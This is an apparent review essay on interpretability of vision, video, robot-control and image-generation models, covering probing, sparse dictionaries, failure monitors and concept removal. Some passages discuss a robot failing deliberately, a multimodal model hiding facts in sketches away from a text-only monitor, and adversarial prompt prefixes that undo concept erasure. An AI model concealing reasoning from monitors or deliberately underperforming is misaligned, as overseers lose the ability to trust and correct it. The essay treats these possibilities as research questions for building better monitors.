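A world model predicts how a scene will change, and a robot may use one to plan its movements. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) looked for physical quantities in three sizes of V-JEPA 2 and in the largest VideoMAE-v2. Both models learn by filling in hidden parts of a video. VideoMAE-v2 reconstructs the pixels, while V-JEPA 2 predicts a more abstract representation of them. The team used probes instead of SAEs, so they could find only the quantities they chose to look for.

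The first test used pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible. In the impossible one, an object might vanish, a cube might turn into a cone, or a moving object might suddenly reverse. A probe could barely tell the two apart from V-JEPA 2's early layers. Its accuracy rose sharply to between 85 and 95 per cent about a third of the way through the network, then declined toward the output. In simulated videos of a rolling ball, the ball's speed was readable from the early layers, but its direction became readable only at the same one-third point.

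The team then suppressed attention between nearby patches in that part of the network. The direction column gives the share of variation a probe could explain, and the other two columns give accuracy in per cent.

| Attention suppressed | Direction of motion | Possible or impossible | Ordinary image classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3 | 33.7 |
| Nearby in space | 0.93 | 62.2 | 33.5 |
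| Nearby in time | 0.83 | 51.9 | 30.3 |
| Both, over shorter distances | 0.14 | 61.7 | 33.1 |

Local attention clearly matters for physics but hardly at all for recognising objects. The two physical tasks depended on it differently. Suppressing attention in time reduced judgements of possibility almost to chance but left direction mostly readable, while the combined suppression did nearly the reverse. This fits the team's finding that the two tasks use nearly separate sets of directions in the activation space. A monitor therefore couldn't rely on one general "physics" feature.

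Direction was also hard to change. To see how widely it was spread, the team trained a probe, removed the activation-space direction it had found, and trained another on what remained. Probe performance fell to chance only after 40 to 50 rounds. Steering along one probe's direction left the decoded angle more than 80 degrees from the target on average, but steering along all of them brought it within half a degree.

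A simple case shows why. Suppose 20 pairs of features each encode the angle of motion, and a later layer averages them. All of them register 0 degrees, and a researcher changes one pair to 90. The average now points at

$$\arctan\left(\frac{1}{19}\right) \approx 3^\circ,$$

which is still 87 degrees from the target. Changing ten of the pairs would move it to 45. A safety tool that adjusted a single feature could appear to work at that feature and leave the model's estimate almost unchanged. Refusal in text models is much easier to control, since one direction does most of the work. However, the team measured success by what probes decoded, so the experiment doesn't show that a robot using V-JEPA 2 would move differently.

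Later studies disagree about where in the network physics is represented. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) found no sharp transition: accuracy peaked at 70.1 per cent at layer 5 but was already 69.8 per cent at layer 0, a difference well within the margin of error. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) tested V-JEPA 2 on the MVP benchmark and found that accuracy rose from 51.6 per cent a quarter of the way through the network to 86.3 per cent at the final layer. Under the one-third account, it should have declined. On another benchmark, accuracy was high three-quarters of the way through. The results may conflict because the benchmarks test different things, but anyone building a monitor would still have to find the right layer for each kind of failure.

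### Robots that see, read and act

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction and produces a robot's movements. Some VLAs, such as OpenVLA, output movements as tokens from their language model. Others, such as π0.5, add a separate network called an action expert. Because VLAs contain language models, tools built for text models may still be of some use. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) cites earlier work by Khan and colleagues in which an SAE trained on text could steer a robot's gripper.

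The most direct attempt to explain a robot's mistakes is MIND, a method that Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) describe in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*. They trained dictionaries on three VLAs and matched the features to a fixed list of concepts, such as "bowl grasped" and "gripper closing next". A feature kept its name only if the concept was true at least 90 per cent of the times the feature fired on new attempts. In OpenVLA, names passed this test even on a task that no part of the method had seen. Neurons, raw coordinates and random directions yielded no names.

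Ahmed and colleagues also clamped the features while the robot moved in simulation. In OpenVLA, this worked for 12 of 14 motion concepts, raising the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25 per cent to at least 92 per cent. In π0.5, the arm moved along the correct axis but in the opposite direction. Clamping the feature for movement in the positive $x$ direction reduced such steps from 36 to 6 per cent, so turning up that feature to correct the robot would have made the error worse.

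The way researchers prepare the activations strongly affects the results. According to Ahmed and colleagues, Swann and colleagues had earlier found that fewer than one in 200 OpenVLA features were general, with most tied to particular scenes. Swann's team averaged all the positions in a frame before training, while MIND keeps them separate. When Grant and colleagues ran π0.5 on a dictionary's reconstruction of averaged activations, its success rate fell from 89.9 to 3.3 per cent, although the reconstruction error was at most 5 per cent. A low error evidently doesn't guarantee that a dictionary has kept the information the robot needs. However, one other VLA did as well with averaging as without it, and for several the collapse disappeared when the team inserted the reconstruction differently.

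MIND raises an alarm when the named features depart from their pattern in successful attempts. The alarm score is a weighted sum, so it splits exactly into contributions:

$$s - \bar{s} = \sum_j w_j\,(z_j - \bar{z}_j).$$

Here $z_j$ measures a feature's recent activity, $\bar{z}_j$ is its average in successful attempts, and $w_j$ is its weight. Suppose "gripper closing next" has a weight of 2 and has recently been active 90 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent in successful attempts. It adds $2 \times 0.7 = 1.4$ to the score. If "bowl grasped" has a weight of −3 and has not been active at all, compared with 60 per cent in successful attempts, it adds $-3 \times (-0.6) = 1.8$. The explanation would then be that the policy was about to close the gripper and never represented the bowl as grasped.

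In simulation with π0.5, the method caught 99 per cent of failures, with false alarms on 3 per cent of successful attempts. A monitor that used raw activations caught 95 per cent, with 6 per cent false alarms. The two were about equal with OpenVLA. On a physical robot, neither was reliably better than chance in its main version, partly because the operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, which left little failure to detect.

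Explaining the failures was harder. The dictionary's names made the alarm readable, but the written diagnosis named the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases, a third of the π0.5 cases, and 3 of the 8 cases that could be scored in a real task with a stove. A mechanical rule applied to the same record did about as well.

### Where a robot keeps its goal

Grant and colleagues tested whether vision-language-action models (VLAs) follow instructions or replay learned movements. They recorded a model's activations during one task and inserted them while it attempted another. With π0.5, the robot followed the recorded task's path 99.6 per cent of the time. When they repeated this on a physical arm and moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials, sometimes closing on nothing. Without the insertion, it went to the object's new position.

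Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy binds its movements to fixed coordinates, and use this to explain why small changes to a scene make VLAs fail. But they inserted the activations into layers 16 and 17 of an 18-layer action expert, at every step. With so little computation left, replaying the recorded movement is close to what one would expect from any controller. The experiment shows that the last layers contain a movement plan, but gives much less evidence about how the robot arrived at it. Without the inserted activations, the robot successfully follows the object, which suggests that it does use what it sees.

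When there was no instruction, editing the vision-language part at the instruction positions restored the right choice of task in four of the five vision-language-action models (VLAs), while random edits did not. Some models hardly needed instructions when the scene made the task obvious. With an empty prompt, one version of OpenVLA succeeded 96 per cent of the time on such tasks, but only 12 per cent of the time when the scene allowed several goals. When told not to do a task, π0.5 completed it in 29 of 30 trials. A probe could identify the type of prompt with over 99 per cent accuracy in every model that takes instructions, so the models contained this information, but it often had little effect on what the robot did.

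### Is language the special case?

Joseph's strongest argument for studying these systems is that language may be a special case, as ordinary algebra is a special case of abstract algebra. She made it in the discussion of her 2024 post, where she objected to the assumption that other modalities will turn out to be an extension of language. The argument doesn't depend on any current robot. She thinks that with language "the deck is already largely stacked in our favor", because people have spent a very long time dividing the world into words and a model trained on text inherits those divisions. A researcher who finds a feature in such a model therefore has a good chance of having a word for it.

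Perception comes with no such divisions. Wine tasters and make-up artists have to invent terms for distinctions that most people can't describe. Bees see ultraviolet light and turtles navigate by magnetic fields, and Joseph expects that future AI systems may have sensors that detect things human languages have no words for. Such a system might divide the world in ways that seem arbitrary to us, or that follow from its objective. She regards DINO's independence from language as either a safety problem or an advantage, depending on the use. Sound would be another test, since a transcript gives the words but not the hesitation in a voice. Joseph was interested in audio but wanted to exploit vision first.

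She called these ideas intuitions that she had yet to formalize, and the evidence since then is mixed. The many features in CLIP that can't be steered could represent concepts that have no name, but there are more ordinary explanations. V-JEPA 2 stores direction of motion in an unfamiliar form, but direction is a familiar concept, and the probes couldn't have found an unfamiliar one. MIND has the same limitation, because it discards every feature that doesn't match its list. The monitor that read raw activations had access to everything the named features left out, but it did no better overall in simulation. Familiar concepts therefore seem to cover most of what a monitor needs to detect failures, at least when the task is picking up bowls.

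The argument also applies to language models. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *Position*, assume that humans and machines have different concepts, and propose that researchers coin new words for the mach  ines' concepts. If text models contain many such concepts, researchers can learn to handle them without leaving text. Joseph's argument is therefore a better reason to develop methods for studying unnamed features than to move researchers to vision, although vision may make the problem harder to overlook.

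### A gripper that closes too early

A sceptic might object that perception modules don't choose goals, so their failures are reliability problems. A frozen encoder that misjudges the distance to a bowl has no aims to correct, and better training data would help more than a dictionary. The objection is persuasive for CLIP and for V-JEPA 2 as the researchers studied it.

It is less clear for agents that learn perception and action together. Jucys and colleagues, including Joseph, studied VPT, an agent that plays Minecraft from the images on the screen. When a villager in brown clothes stood still under green leaves, VPT punched the villager to death. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, which means competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation. But they also say VPT mistook the villager for a tree trunk, so it may have been pursuing the right goal, collecting wood, and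 misidentified what was in front of it. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing what VPT represented, which can't be determined from its behaviour alone.

The same ambiguity arises when a robot closes its gripper short of a bowl. The robot may have misjudged the bowl's position or decided to close too soon. Both would be reliability failures, and MIND is designed to distinguish them. The robot may instead have been carrying out a task that the scene suggested but the user hadn't requested. That is closer to an alignment failure, and the results with ignored instructions make it a realistic possibility, though nothing in them suggests a hidden aim. A robot could also in principle fail deliberately. Detecting that would involve checking whether it represented the bowl's true position while reaching somewhere else. MIND is far from being able to show this, since it identifies the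 right type of ordinary failure in only 15 of 48 cases.

The evidence supports Joseph's view somewhat better on the physical details. In a version of the video study subtitled *Toward Safe Embodied AI*, Joseph and her co-authors argue that developers should check what world models represent before relying on them, because a misjudged trajectory, force or contact can do immediate and irreversible harm. They recommend monitors that combine many features from the middle of the network. Their results support this for trajectories, where a single feature captures little of the direction of motion. They didn't test force or contact, so we don't know whether V-JEPA 2 represents the moment when the gripper touches something, or whether anyone could name that representation if it exists.

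On present evidence the sceptic is mostly right, and a robotics company has better reasons to fund this work than an alignment team does. That would change if developers moved planning into world models that don't use language. The case for studying language models first depends on agents writing down what they intend to do, and a robot that planned entirely in a video model's activations would produce no written plan for researchers to read.

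## Image and video generators: alignment or content moderation

A text-to-image model turns a written prompt into a picture without any readable steps in between. But unlike a robot, an ordinary image generator doesn't plan or act, so alignment researchers have less reason to look inside one. Much of the work on decomposing these models aims to stop them from producing particular content, such as nudity or images in an artist's style. A sceptic could fairly ask whether this work is more than content moderation.

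### One network, many noise levels

*Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) divides a typical text-to-image model into three parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, a denoiser repeatedly removes noise from a compressed image, and a decoder expands the result into pixels. In older versions of Stable Diffusion, the open model family that most of these studies use, the denoiser typically runs about 50 times per picture with the same weights. Its cross-attention layers let each patch of the image use information from the words in the prompt.

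At the start of generation, a patch of the image is almost pure noise, so a "dog" feature that fires there can only relate to what will appear. Near the end, it may respond to visible fur. The feature's effect can also change, since it's easier to add a dog to an empty lawn before the network has drawn the grass. A label based on finished pictures may therefore not hold at every step.

*Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung, Poduval and colleagues, 2026) describes three existing designs: a separate dictionary for each step, one dictionary reused at every step, and one dictionary that also receives the step number. Yeung and colleagues wanted each feature to cover the whole process, so that a researcher could see when it acts. A dictionary could be trained on a patch's activations from all steps at once, but neighbouring steps are so similar that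 it would use many of its features to represent content carried over from the step before.

Their method, ReSAE, predicts each activation from the previous one and keeps what the prediction missed:

$$r_i = a_i - (W_i\, a_{i-1} + b_i).$$

Here $a_i$ is a patch's activation at step $i$, and $W_i$ and $b_i$ are fitted to many generated pictures. Suppose the activation is a single number, each prediction is 0.9 times the previous activation, and the activations are 1, 0.9, 2.81 and 2.53. The residuals after the first value are 0, 2 and roughly 0. Something entered at the third step and persisted, but only the third step has a large residual.

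Yeung and colleagues sampled six of the 50 steps in Stable Diffusion 1.5. ReSAE captured 31 per cent of the variation in the residuals, compared with 18 per cent for a dictionary trained on the raw sequences, so it gives researchers a better record of when things happen. However, it captured less of the variation in the raw activations, 47 per cent compared with 58.

Researchers can avoid most of this difficulty. *One-Step is Enough* (2024) applied SAEs to SDXL-Turbo, a faster relative of Stable Diffusion that needs only one to four steps. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) instead steered images by decomposing the text encoder, which runs only once per picture. Earlier research, summarised in *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, gives some reason to expect this to work,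 because it found styles and copyrighted objects spread across the denoiser's layers but localised in the text encoder. However, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025) warn in *SAEmnesia* that working only on the text encoder can leave a model open to attacks that exploit its deeper parts.

### When a picture takes shape

Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, trained SAEs on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to find out when a picture takes shape. They ran the model on 200,000 prompts and recorded what three cross-attention blocks added to the residual stream near the beginning, middle and end of the 50 denoising steps. One block was in the part of the denoiser that shrinks the image, one was at its narrowest point, and one was in the part that enlarges the image again. They trained a separate SAE for each combination of block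 and step.

To label the features, they generated pictures and used standard vision software to outline and name every object. They gave a feature an object's name only if the area where the feature fired overlapped enough with the object's outline. This produced a list of object names for each feature, which they summarised by averaging the names' word vectors.

They then tried to predict a picture's layout before it was generated. For each position, they took the most active features, compared their word vectors with a word from the prompt, and marked the positions where the match was close. For a prompt describing several men walking on dirt with palm trees behind them, the method could predict where the objects would be from activations during the first step, when the model's best estimate of the final image still showed nothing recognisable.

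The researchers also tested whether the features caused the layout. To put an object in one quarter of the picture, they added its features' directions inside that quarter and subtracted them elsewhere:

$$\Delta_p \leftarrow \begin{cases} \Delta_p + \beta \sum_{c} f_c & \text{inside the chosen quarter,} \\ \Delta_p - \sum_{c} f_c & \text{elsewhere.} \end{cases}$$

Here $\Delta_p$ is what the block adds at position $p$, $f_c$ is the direction of one of the object's features, and $\beta$ sets the strength. They changed the activations directly because passing them through the dictionary would have added its reconstruction error to the image. With the prompt "An apple in a basket", the apples appeared at the bottom right, as intended. To change the style, they added a single feature's direction at every position.

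Edits in the early steps controlled the layout. By the middle steps the layout was final, but edits could still change the style, and near the end they changed only fine texture. So a researcher who tested the apple feature only at the end would wrongly conclude that it has no influence on where apples go. The result is also encouraging for monitoring, because a filter could detect a forbidden subject before the model has drawn it.

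It is harder to find a feature that makes only one precise change. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 150 dictionaries on two newer generators that need only one step, and set 1,000 editing tasks, such as turning a dress red without changing the rest of the picture. They represented each feature by the 64 image patches that activated it most strongly. They then used SigLIP 2, a model that places images and text in a shared space, to pick the feature whose patches best matched the words of the request.

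At best, steering with one such feature achieved 86 per cent of the improvement from steering with a direction computed from the desired picture. This estimate is generous, because the researchers chose the best steering strength separately for each task and used SigLIP 2 both to select the features and to judge the results. Doubling the steering strength of one "red dress" feature brought the dress no closer to the request but nearly doubled the changes to the rest of the image. A dictionary could reconstruct activations well while leaving many of its features unused, so low reconstruction error doesn't show that it will be useful for editing.

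### Removing styles and objects

Removal has attracted more attention than editing. Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, trained one dictionary for styles and another for objects, each on a single cross-attention block of Stable Diffusion 1.5 across all 50 steps. To find the features for a concept, they compared each feature's share of the total activation in pictures with the concept and pictures without it. When one of the selected features fired more strongly than its average, they changed its activation to

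$$f_i \leftarrow \gamma\, \mu_i\, f_i,$$

where $\mu_i$ is the feature's average activation in pictures that contain the concept and $\gamma$ is a negative number.

SAeUron was tested on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of 50 artistic styles and 20 objects. Classifiers check whether the model has stopped drawing the target concept, and whether it can still draw other concepts of the same kind and concepts of the other kind. For styles, SAeUron averaged 97.9 per cent over the three measures. ESD, which fine-tunes the model away from a concept, averaged 91.2 per cent, and SalUn, which changes only the weights most closely tied to a concept, averaged 90.6 per cent. For objects, SalUn averaged 94.3 per cent and SAeUron 83.7 per cent. SAeUron also made generation about 10 per cent slower.

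These scores don't account for damage to the image, because the benchmark counts a removal as successful whenever the classifier fails to recognise the target, so a ruined picture can pass. In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model to check for visible damage such as grey blobs and ghostly outlines. It flagged 57 per cent of the images from which SAeUron had removed an object, compared with 2 per cent when nothing had been removed.

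The formula suggests why. In the earlier toy example, a patch had the activation $(2.56,\ 3.08,\ 1.50)$, with "dog" present at strength 4. Suppose dog pictures activate that feature at 2 on average, and $\gamma$ is −5. The new strength is $-5 \times 2 \times 4 = -40$, and the patch becomes

$$-40 \times (0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0) + (0.16,\ -0.12,\ 1.50) = (-23.84,\ -32.12,\ 1.50).$$

Setting the feature to zero would have left only the grass and the error. This edit instead produces a vector that points away from "dog" and is more than nine times as long as the original, which the rest of the network never learned to handle. Cassano and colleagues measured a similar increase in the real model, where activations normally had a length of about 100 but reached 1,000 after steering. Weaker edits did less damage but often left the object in the picture.

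Their alternative uses the dictionary only to find the object. Wherever its features fire, the method replaces the patch's activation with one from a random patch elsewhere in the same image, so the network receives only vectors it produced itself. They tried this with SAeUron and two other dictionaries, which were trained with labels to tie each concept to a particular feature. The table gives percentages for removing objects.

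| Method | Target removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept | Average | Damaged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 92.2 | 55.8 | 44.2 | 64.1 | not given |
| SalUn | 86.9 | 96.4 | 99.6 | 94.3 | not given |
| SAeUron | 87.2 | 85.6 | 74.1 | 82.3 | 57.0 |
| SAeUron, with replacement | 85.4 | 81.1 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 16.3 |
| SAEmnesia | 94.7 | 91.4 | 88.5 | 91.5 | 49.8 |
| SAEmnesia, with replacement | 91.4 | 91.9 | 98.0 | 93.5 | 15.5 |
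| G-SAE | 78.1 | 96.1 | 95.6 | 89.9 | 43.1 |
| G-SAE, with replacement | 94.0 | 96.1 | 95.9 | 95.3 | 22.5 |

Replacement reduces the damage. When 26 participants compared pairs of SAEmnesia images with and without replacement, they preferred replacement in 885 of 927 judgements, excluding ties. The automated check may have understated the damage. On a smaller set of images, human raters found damage in 90.7 per cent of SAEmnesia's pictures, while the check flagged 39.5 per cent.

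The best dictionary with replacement beats SalUn by one percentage point on average, which is about the margin of error. Without a damage rate for SalUn, we can't tell from these figures which method produces better pictures. The results also come from a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned for the benchmark on the same styles and objects. On SDXL-Turbo, steering and replacement each removed the target only about 14 per cent of the time.

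### Nudity and deliberate attacks

Cassano and colleagues also compared methods on 4,703 images from prompts that tend to produce nudity. A detector counted 743 exposed body parts, including feet and armpits, in the images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. SAeUron reduced this to 18, and a version of SAEmnesia that steers two features reduced it to 9. Among methods without a dictionary, ESD left 123, CPE 40 and AdvUn 28, so decomposition seems to do very well here.

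Image damage could account for some of that success, though. Single-feature SAEmnesia left 47 exposed body parts, but 98 per cent of its images were visibly damaged. Replacement reduced the share of damaged images to 39.7 per cent and the number of exposed parts to 27. A low count doesn't show that the model drew a clothed person, because a detector won't find many body parts in a grey blob either.

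Dictionaries may allow finer distinctions than other methods. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) treats "naked woman" and "naked man" as separate concepts and reports removing either while largely keeping the other. Methods without dictionaries are also improving. *Empty SPACE* (2026) makes the model's cross-attention sparse and reports that this removes nudity better than many existing methods do, including when attackers write the prompts.

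Attackers can often recover concepts that a removal method seems to have removed. Cywiński and Deja attacked SAeUron by searching for a five-token prefix that would restore the concept, and reported a minimal drop in performance. Cassano and colleagues ran the same kind of attack on objects and found that SAeUron's removal rate fell from 83.7 to 34.2 per cent. SAEmnesia's fell from 97.6 to 57.5 per cent, and replacement made little difference after the attack. SAeUron was always weaker on objects than on styles, which might partly explain why the two results differ. Even so, a company should assume that a determined user can get around these filters.

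Anyone who has the model's weights can also detach the dictionary, which restores the original model exactly. SAEmnesia presents this as an advantage, and it is one for a company that runs the model on its own servers. In an openly released model, however, the removal works only if users choose to leave the dictionary attached.

### The uses that researchers name

Cywiński and Deja give pornography and copyrighted images, including copies of artists' styles made without consent, as reasons for their work on removal. Both papers by Cassano and colleagues give similar reasons. Cywiński and Deja also note that someone could use their method to promote harmful content instead. *EraseSAE* (2026) extends removal to text-to-video models.

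Other studies have different aims. Xu and colleagues mainly want to edit images on request. Yeung and colleagues want to understand how an image develops. Tinaz and colleagues do too, and they also hope for better editing tools. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) looks for concepts that generators handle badly. The survey adds two more aims, correcting misleading correlations and helping models combine familiar concepts in new ways.

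None of these stated purposes concerns whether a system has or conceals aims of its own, which is unsurprising, since a denoiser that turns "a dog on a lawn" into a picture has little to conceal. If it draws a nude that its developers wanted to prevent, they can fix the problem with a better filter, without asking what the model was trying to achieve. The sceptic's charge is therefore accurate for most of the removal work and only slightly unfair to the rest, much of which serves picture editing or basic science.

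Preventing sexual images of people who didn't consent is still a good reason to improve filters. But someone choosing projects to advance alignment needs a different reason, and the advocates have offered three.

### Small models with known answers

In the discussion of Joseph and Nanda's 2024 post, a commenter argued that studying image generators might teach researchers things that also apply to language models. Stable Diffusion produces impressive results but is tiny compared with language models, so there is less to explain. Some image models also have inputs for which the correct output is known. An autoencoder should reproduce the picture it compressed. A network that stores a single three-dimensional scene should give the right colour at every point, and a researcher who built the scene in modelling software can look that colour up. With language, nobody knows the ideal probability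 for each possible next word, so researchers can judge only roughly whether a component helped.

The point about size has held up reasonably well. Small generators let Xu and colleagues compare dictionaries across two models, five layers, three types of SAE and five ways of preparing the activations. But much of the work on removal still uses versions of Stable Diffusion from 2022, and the findings may not apply to current image models, let alone language models.

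The point about known answers applies less well to the denoiser, the part researchers have concentrated on decomposing. No single picture is the correct response to the prompt "a dog on a lawn". Even one denoising step lacks a known answer, because many clean images could have produced the same noisy mixture. The best prediction is an average over all of them, which nobody can calculate for real photographs. The autoencoder inside Stable Diffusion fits the argument much better, and the commenter thought understanding it would be "a huge deal", but none of these studies focuses on it.

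So far, the studies describe methods and findings moving from language to images. Researchers first built SAEs, and some of the improvements that generator studies now use, for language models. Cassano and colleagues, for example, adapted G-SAE from language models. Their main finding, that a feature can be good for detection and poor for steering, also had a precedent in text. They cite a benchmark by Wu and colleagues on which SAEs did much worse than simple methods at steering language models. The generator results make the conclusion more credible and show vividly what a bad edit looks like, but it came first from work on text.

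There still seems to be no documented case of a method moving from an image generator to a language model. The closest precedents come from other work on vision. Researchers traced circuits, groups of connected components that perform a task together, in image classifiers before they did so in language models. Sparse coding, an ancestor of the SAE, came partly from attempts to explain how the visual cortex represents images. These cases make the commenter's hope reasonable, but they aren't evidence about generators in particular.

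A useful test would be to try the replacement method on a language model. A researcher could use a dictionary to find the token positions where a concept is present, then replace those activations with others from the same text. This may well fail, since it is easier to replace one patch of grass with another than one word with another. A modified version that worked without harming the rest of the answer would be the kind of example the commenter's argument needs.

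### Concepts without names

The same commenter made another argument, similar to Joseph's view that language may be the special case. Because language seems so transparent, researchers choose a familiar concept and then look for the part of the model that handles it. They also tend to call a feature interpretable when it matches something they already have a word for. Yet much of language models' power may come from useful concepts that people have never named, each of which the commenter called a "frobnoloid".

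The gap is much easier to notice in images. A viewer can see that a generator has rendered the light on a wet street correctly without being able to say what it got right. The commenter hoped that researchers who had to deal with concepts that have no name in images would learn to deal with them in text.

Researchers have mostly avoided concepts that have no name. Tinaz and colleagues label a feature only when it matches an object that vision software can name. *SAEmnesia* ties features to words from the prompts, and *CASL* (2026) aligns them with concepts defined in advance. Cywiński and Deja start with a known concept and search for its features. These choices are sensible when the goal is to remove a known object, such as a horse, from pictures, but they also let researchers work on images without studying unnamed concepts.

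Two of the methods could help with such concepts, though their developers had other goals. Xu and colleagues represent a feature by the patches that activate it, without a verbal description. They search these collections of patches with words, but a researcher could presumably search with a picture instead. The method drops any feature that fires in fewer than 64 of the sampled images, so it would miss rare concepts. Yeung and colleagues record when a feature acts and where in the picture, so a researcher can know both before anyone has labeled the feature.

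In a stricter test, researchers would choose features that nobody can name, predict how steering each one will change new pictures, and have people who haven't seen the predictions judge the results. Reliable success would show that researchers can understand a feature without having a word for it. They would still have to adapt the method to text, where many examples take longer to look at and a shared pattern may be harder to spot. The possibility of understanding unnamed features is a better reason to study generators than anything in the work on removal, but it currently rests on an intuition about images and on methods that nobody has tested for this purpose.

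### Networks that reason and draw

The sceptic's argument that image generators pose a content moderation problem rather than an alignment problem is weakest for systems that both reason in text and generate images. In some of these systems, a language model writes a prompt for a separate diffusion model, so the reasoning stays in the language model and the generator only draws the image. But if one network produces both the text and the image, the same features may contribute to both, and a researcher who ignores the images misses some of what the system does.

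A model that generates both text and images might also use images to reason. When planning how to move furniture through a doorway, it could sketch several arrangements before answering, then mention only the one that worked in its written reasoning. A monitor that read only the text would miss the other sketches. In principle, the model could also use a picture to record information that it left out of its written report.

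Researchers have little direct evidence about any of this. The survey says they could potentially use the logit lens, which reads a prediction from each layer, on models that both understand and generate images, but it cites no results from doing so. If the model builds pictures from image tokens, the predictions at those tokens' positions would be codes for small pieces of a picture, and most of these codes have no names either. A researcher might have to decode groups of them into images to interpret them.

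The closest evidence comes from models that draw in code. Tarng and colleagues found features in ordinary text that control a smile in a drawing by Claude, which suggests that text tools can be very useful when the picture is written as text. An image made of image tokens could be very different. Work on ordinary diffusion models doesn't resolve the question, because their denoisers do no reasoning in words.

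Researchers could take a small open model that generates both text and images and train it to complete a task using a fact that it shows in its sketches but never mentions in its text. They could then check whether a dictionary trained only on text detects the fact before the answer appears. If it does, studying the text side would be enough to catch that sort of concealment. If only a dictionary trained on the image positions detects it, alignment researchers would have a reason beyond content moderation to decompose image generation.

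## How laboratories, funders and researchers have divided their effort

Large AI laboratories have the models, computing power and staff to run most of the experiments proposed so far. But the best-known laboratories have chosen to concentrate their published interpretability work on text, even though the field began with images.

### From image classifiers to language models

In 2020 Chris Olah and his colleagues at OpenAI traced how an image classifier builds a detector for cars out of detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies. A year later, OpenAI researchers found neurons in CLIP that each responded to one subject in several forms. The best-known neuron fired on photographs of spiders, pictures of the word "spider" and drawings of Spider-Man. They also described the typographic attacks that Joseph and colleagues later used to test CLIP's features.

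By the end of 2021, Olah and several others had moved to Anthropic and were studying small language models. They argued that language models were coming into wide use, and that these open-ended systems could behave harmfully in ways their developers might notice only years later. They also pointed out that researchers had tried to reverse-engineer vision models but had made no comparable attempt on language models.

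Joseph made that last argument, the one from neglect, in 2024 with the modalities swapped. Language was the neglected area in 2021, but researchers have since moved into it, so neglect is now a much weaker reason to study it. The argument from open-endedness has held up better, because the agents that developers now worry about still run on language models. The researchers who left vision didn't claim that images are unimportant for safety, and their move isn't evidence for that view.

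### Google DeepMind's text dictionaries

Google DeepMind has published very large sets of dictionaries for language models. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) covers Gemma 2, which accepts only text. Gemma Scope 2, which McDougall and colleagues released on 19 December 2025, covers Gemma 3, whose three largest versions also accept images. The team knew of no larger open release of interpretability tools by an AI laboratory.

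| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every layer of the 2B and 9B models, some layers of the 27B | Every layer of all five models, from 270M to 27B |
| Training data | Text | Text, then chat |
| Stored activations | About 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) | About 110 petabytes |
| Parameters trained | Hundreds of billions | Over 1 trillion |
| Computing | Over 20% of what GPT-3's training took | No total given |

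Most of the storage comes from simple multiplication. Activations in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 have 3,584 numbers, and Lieberum and colleagues stored each number in 4 bytes. For 8 billion tokens at one place in the network, that makes

$$8 \times 10^9 \times 3{,}584 \times 4 \approx 1.15 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes},$$

or about 115 terabytes. They trained dictionaries at three places in every layer. They kept the activations because computing them again even once would typically have cost at least ten times as much as storing them for 10 to 100 days. They also acknowledged that such costs limit what researchers outside industry can do, and gave this as a reason for publishing the dictionaries.

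Gemma Scope 2 also includes transcoders, which learn to reproduce what part of a layer does to its input, so that researchers can trace a computation from one feature to the next. The most complete kind spans all the layers at once. Without special shortcuts, the compute it needs grows with the square of the number of layers, and McDougall and colleagues trained it only for the two smallest models, neither of which accepts images.

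The technical paper gives no reason for leaving images out. It lists problems that the team hopes others will study, including jailbreaks, unfaithful chains of thought, and whether dictionaries can show that a model is planning deceptively or pursuing a hidden goal, but none of them concerns images. Images may have been left out mostly because the team works on language models. The announcement names it as the Language Model Interpretability Team.

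### A change of strategy

A few weeks before the release, the same group had announced that it would no longer make full reverse-engineering its main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote that they were disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, their own and others'. They found that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviour that matters most today, which involves large models, complex environments and long chains of thought.

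These researchers now choose a problem that bears on whether advanced AI goes well, then track their progress with a proxy task, a smaller test with a measurable result. Their examples include finding the hidden goal of a model deliberately trained to have one, and predicting which prompt changes will stop unwanted behaviour. They start with prompting, steering, probing and reading the chain of thought, and turn to more complex methods only when these fail. They still allow exploratory projects, but with a time limit and a proxy task at the end.

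Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, supported the change with a case from Anthropic. When researchers there studied whether Claude Sonnet could tell it was being tested, simple steering of its activations worked better than complex methods. In a podcast interview with Wiblin, Nanda said the most ambitious vision for the field was probably dead.

The new strategy brings Nanda, who had collaborated on Joseph's 2024 post, close to the standard its main critic proposed, that a useful method should do something specific better than existing methods. It also gives a reason to doubt full decomposition of any model, so it doesn't favour text over images, a point neither of them discussed. A project on agents that misread screenshots could meet all of the team's criteria if it had a good proxy task. D'Incà and colleagues' work on refusal already looks much like this, since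 they used one averaged direction and measured how many unsafe pictures the model refused.

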